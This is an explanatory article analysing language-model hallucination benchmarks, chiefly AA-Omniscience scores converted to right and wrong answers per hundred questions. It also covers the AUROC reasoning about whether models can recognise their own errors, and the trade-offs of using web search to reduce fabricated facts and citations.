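At the launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models but guessed so often that neither scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but answered few questions correctly. In the March 2026 figures, it got about 17 right and 22 wrong per hundred questions.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the lead mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. Later models improved in different ways. The table converts published scores into answers per hundred questions, rounded to whole numbers. "Other" combines refusals with partly correct answers. Reasoning settings are in brackets.

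| Model | Right | Wrong | Other | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41 | 49 | 11 | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38 | 32 | 30 | 51% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46 | 33 | 21 | 61% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |

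The first five rows use the March 2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues. Their April figures for GPT-5.5, an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, imply 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Their September figures for Claude Fable 5.1, 67% and 43, imply 24.

A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. The lowest rate in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. No model of that size in the March figures got more than 7% of the questions right, so MiniCPM5-1B probably declined nearly all of them.

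The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models has both fallen and risen between releases. It fell from 82% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 80% for GPT-5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was also 4 points more accurate. Astra therefore gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol. These swings look more like changes in how readily each model guesses than steady improvement in self-knowledge, which would not produce them. However, the models also ran at different reasoning settings.

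Those settings affect the scores. Reasoning at its highest setting instead of a medium one made GPT-5.2 attempt more questions, raising its right answers from 38 to 44 per hundred and its wrong ones from 38 to 45. Extended reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers from 42 to 33 per hundred, while its right answers rose from 45 to 46. Each comparison uses a single model, so its stored knowledge is the same in both runs.

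### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The most striking change is between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of questions answered incorrectly fell from 40.1% to 22.3%, while the share answered correctly barely changed, from 55.9% to 55.3%.

This appears to contradict Yona and colleagues' conjecture that models can't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to remove their errors without losing many right answers too. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is simply Gemini 3 Pro with a better sense of when to decline, it withheld 44% of the older model's wrong answers and about 1% of its right ones. In Yona and colleagues' simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding 44% of the wrong answers also means withholding about 16% of the right ones, which would be nine answers here. If confidence scores follow bell curves, withholding that many wrong answers and so few right ones requires an AUROC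 of about 0.93, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that they found in published studies.

But the new version may also know more. Suppose that, when made to answer, it attempted the same 96 questions as Gemini 3 Pro and got 60 right. It would then have withheld about five right answers, and the same calculation would give an AUROC of only 0.78. A four-point gain in knowledge would therefore bring the result back into the usual range. That is not a large gain compared with the nine points of accuracy that Gemini 3 Pro gained when its reasoning setting was changed from low to high.

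Z AI's GLM models followed the same pattern. Per hundred questions, GLM-4.7 gave 29 right answers and 64 wrong ones, while GLM-5 gave 27 right and 25 wrong. If the models differed only in when they declined to answer, these figures would imply an AUROC of about 0.88, but here too the two models may differ in what they know.

Even if knowledge didn't change, the first errors a model removes may be the easiest to recognize, such as guesses at names it has never seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 22 questions wrong, and its results don't show how many right answers it would lose by removing those errors too.

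### Scores on version 1.1

The Gemini 4 models improved much more, but they were tested on the new question set, version 1.1. It leaves out the old public questions, so training on those can't directly explain the models' scores. Artificial Analysis reports a median drop of 0.6 points from the old set to the new one, and Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. The two sets therefore seem similar in difficulty, but small score differences between them mean little.

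Artificial Analysis lists a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These determine its accuracy. If *c* is the number of right answers per hundred,

54 = *c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*)

which gives *c* ≈ 58.6. Carbon therefore gave about 59 right answers and fewer than 5 wrong ones. For Gemini 4 Argon, Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% but does not place it among the top three by net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, which limits its accuracy to about 49%. The same reasoning gives upper limits for Claude Opus 5.5, because the third-highest accuracy is 66%.

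| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66 | at most 18 | at most 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49 | 2 to 4 | 4% | at most 46 |

GPT-6 Astra, which led the old set in September with 44 points, is not among the top three on the new one.

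Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon but is probably more useful to most people, because it gives at least ten more right answers per hundred and at most about three more wrong ones. Carbon ranks first only on net score, which also rewards knowledge, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls it the least likely to hallucinate. Claude Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per hundred than Carbon, but 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise.

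### Does this close the discrimination gap?

Carbon's result is harder to reconcile with the conjecture than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, because so few errors remain. How hard depends on how many questions Carbon would get right if it had to answer all of them, which nobody has published. The table gives three possibilities, counting partly correct answers as refusals and again assuming that confidence scores follow bell curves.

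| Right answers if Carbon had to answer everything | Right answers it withholds | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 68 | 9 | 0.94 |
| 78 | 19 | 0.85 |

If Carbon could answer 60 questions correctly, it recognizes the limits of its knowledge almost perfectly. If it could answer 78, its AUROC is at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues describe, and it keeps its error rate low by withholding a quarter of the answers it would have gotten right. Carbon's 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones are not far from the 54 and 5 per hundred in their simulation at that AUROC.

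The middle row seems more likely than the last. The highest accuracy any model has reached on this question set is 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted about nine questions in ten. To reach 78%, Carbon would have to know considerably more than any model has shown. An AUROC near 0.94 would be well outside the published range, though the exact value depends on the bell curves. If the only confidence signal is whether Carbon answers or declines, the three AUROC values are 0.93, 0.86 and 0.77.

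Ordinary scores don't show how many right answers a model withholds, but a test that makes it answer can. In an older SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its right answers from 37 to 46 per hundred questions. Assuming it then answered every question, its usual caution had avoided 24 of 54 possible errors but withheld 9 of 46 possible right answers, or about 20%. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.7.

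Running the same test on Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, Argon and Carbon would distinguish between the two explanations. If the newer models got many of their declined questions right when made to guess, they would be withholding correct answers, which is the utility tax that Yona and colleagues predict. If they got almost none right, better self-knowledge would account for most of the improvement. The test needs only a different instruction and the existing questions. Most outside researchers can't yet run it on Carbon, because Google first released the model only to selected cybersecurity companies, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

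Until someone runs that test, Carbon's score is evidence against the stronger version of the conjecture, which treats heavy losses as unavoidable, but doesn't refute it. The score isn't evidence against the cautious version, which says only that models must decline often if they lack a strong ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Carbon did decline often, leaving more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and about 7% of the answers it gave were still wrong. The questions also have short, definite answers and come with an instruction to decline when unsure. A model might decline when it should on such questions and still invent a detail in a long biography.

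### What developers say they changed

In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google claims its lowest "fabrication rate" yet for another model in the series, but the figure comes from internal tests in Antigravity, its software for coding agents, and may have little to do with recalling facts. Engadget reports that Google claims Carbon is more transparent and honest, including on a test of unsupported claims. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi notes that Argon hallucinates less and summarizes the training described in its model card as the usual data and typical methods. None of these accounts shows whether Google rewarded refusals, trained the model on more facts, or had it check its answers while reasoning.

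Reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers, which Wei and colleagues used on Llama, could produce this pattern. Gemini's developers may have used something similar on a far larger model, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

Developers now have a stronger reason to reduce guessing. AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models. The latest version gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to "non-hallucination". If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets 60% of questions right and 5% wrong should expect to gain from attempting another question only when it is more than about 60% sure of the answer. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change.

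### Hallucinations with search

People increasingly use models that can search the web. Search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which self-knowledge cannot do. But models with search still make many errors on harder, more open-ended tasks.

*HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each question starts a conversation with follow-up questions, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge looks for the sources and checks whether they support what the model wrote. The strongest model with search, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search and about 60% without it.

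The judge distinguishes between a source that doesn't exist and a real source that doesn't support the claim. Search reduced invented sources much more than unsupported content. This makes sense because a model with search results can copy a real title and address, but it still has to read the document correctly and avoid adding details that aren't there. Many of the remaining errors are therefore closer to the intrinsic kind, in which a model contradicts or goes beyond a text it has, than to a wrong birthday recalled from memory.

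These *HalluHard* percentages are not comparable with AA-Omniscience's. Claude Opus 4.5 happened to have the same 60% hallucination rate on the older AA-Omniscience set, but there it amounts to about 32 wrong answers per hundred questions. *HalluHard* checks the claims in long answers against their sources, so a true statement with the wrong citation can count as a hallucination. A model also can't do well on it just by recognizing which short questions to skip.

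### Knowing when to search

Yona and colleagues argue that search makes self-knowledge more important, because a model has to decide whether to search, what to search for, whether to trust the results and when to stop. For example, a model that doesn't detect its own uncertainty about a date has no reason to look the date up.

To illustrate the value of this ability, suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory, and gets any question right 85% of the time after a search. These numbers are invented, and the rows with an AUROC again assume bell curves.

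| When the model searches | Searches | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| On 40 questions picked at random | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| On the 40 it is least sure of, AUROC 0.85 | 40 | 83 | 17 |
| On the 60 it is least sure of, AUROC 0.85 | 60 | 87 | 13 |
| On the 40 it would get wrong | 40 | 94 | 6 |
| Always | 100 | 85 | 15 |

With perfect self-knowledge, the model is more accurate than if it always searched, because bad search results don't replace answers it already knew. If its self-knowledge has an AUROC of 0.85, this advantage almost disappears, but the model can still skip 40 to 60 searches. In general, the model should answer from memory only when that is more likely to be right than answering after a search, with some allowance for the resources a search uses.

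In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) describe how models use search and other tools for steps they could do from memory. After they trained models on examples that explain when a tool is necessary, tool use fell by 24% and performance rose by more than 37%. The training also taught the models how to solve such tasks, so better self-knowledge may not account for the whole gain.

Unnecessary documents can also cause errors. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PopQA, tested this with GPT-3. On about 10% of the questions, GPT-3 answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when given a retrieved passage. Retrieval helped most with little-known subjects and could hurt with famous ones. The share is probably lower today, because GPT-3 is an old model and the retrieval system was much weaker than a modern search engine.

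Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters when a model has search, because the model has to know what to search for. They give the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. Self-knowledge would also help here, because a model that recognized its expansion of the letters as a guess could search for "MCP" first.

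### Knowing what to trust

A model with search results may have to choose between a source and its own memory. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied such conflicts in *ClashEval*, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, passages in which they had altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models replaced their own correct answer with the passage's wrong one more than 60% of the time.

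The models were less likely to adopt an altered answer when it was far from the correct one, and more likely to adopt the passage's answer when the token probabilities of their own first answer were low. So a model's confidence already affects how readily it adopts a source's answer, which helps only if that confidence is a reasonably good guide to whether its own answer is right. A model that is wrongly sure that the energy content of coal coke is 28.0 may reject a page that gives the correct 24.8, while one that is unsure of a correct dosage may accept a typing error.

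When a model uses search, it needs to judge sources as well as its own knowledge, for example by checking who published a source, when, and whether others agree. Someone who doesn't remember a dosage can still tell a regulator's website from an anonymous forum post.

### The case for always searching

The opposite view is that developers should have the model search for every factual question instead of relying on its memory. The model would then not have to recognize its own confident errors, which is the hardest problem. For example, a model that confidently attributes the wrong paper to Andrej Karpathy would not search for the right one unless a rule required it. Users would also get a source they can check.

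The calculation above supports this view if search is good enough. If searching gave the right answer 97% of the time instead of 85%, a model that always searched would get 97 questions right, and one with perfect self-knowledge would get about 99. A model gains less from knowing when to skip search as search gets better and cheaper.

A developer can also reduce the number of searches without asking the model how sure it is. Mallen and colleagues used retrieval only when the Wikipedia page for a question's subject had fewer visits than a set threshold. This was more accurate and cost less than always retrieving, though the rule would not trigger a search for obscure facts about famous people.

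Searching every time is slower and more expensive, especially for an agent that handles thousands of small facts in one task. Some questions also contain private information that a user wouldn't want to send to a search engine, and many facts don't appear on any accessible page. Even with documents in the prompt, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained to avoid errors got 19% of CRAG's questions wrong.

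The rule only covers when to search. The model still has to detect when a page doesn't support its claim, when two pages contradict each other, or when neither contains the answer. If it fills in the missing information from memory, the user gets a hallucination with a citation, which may be more convincing than one without.
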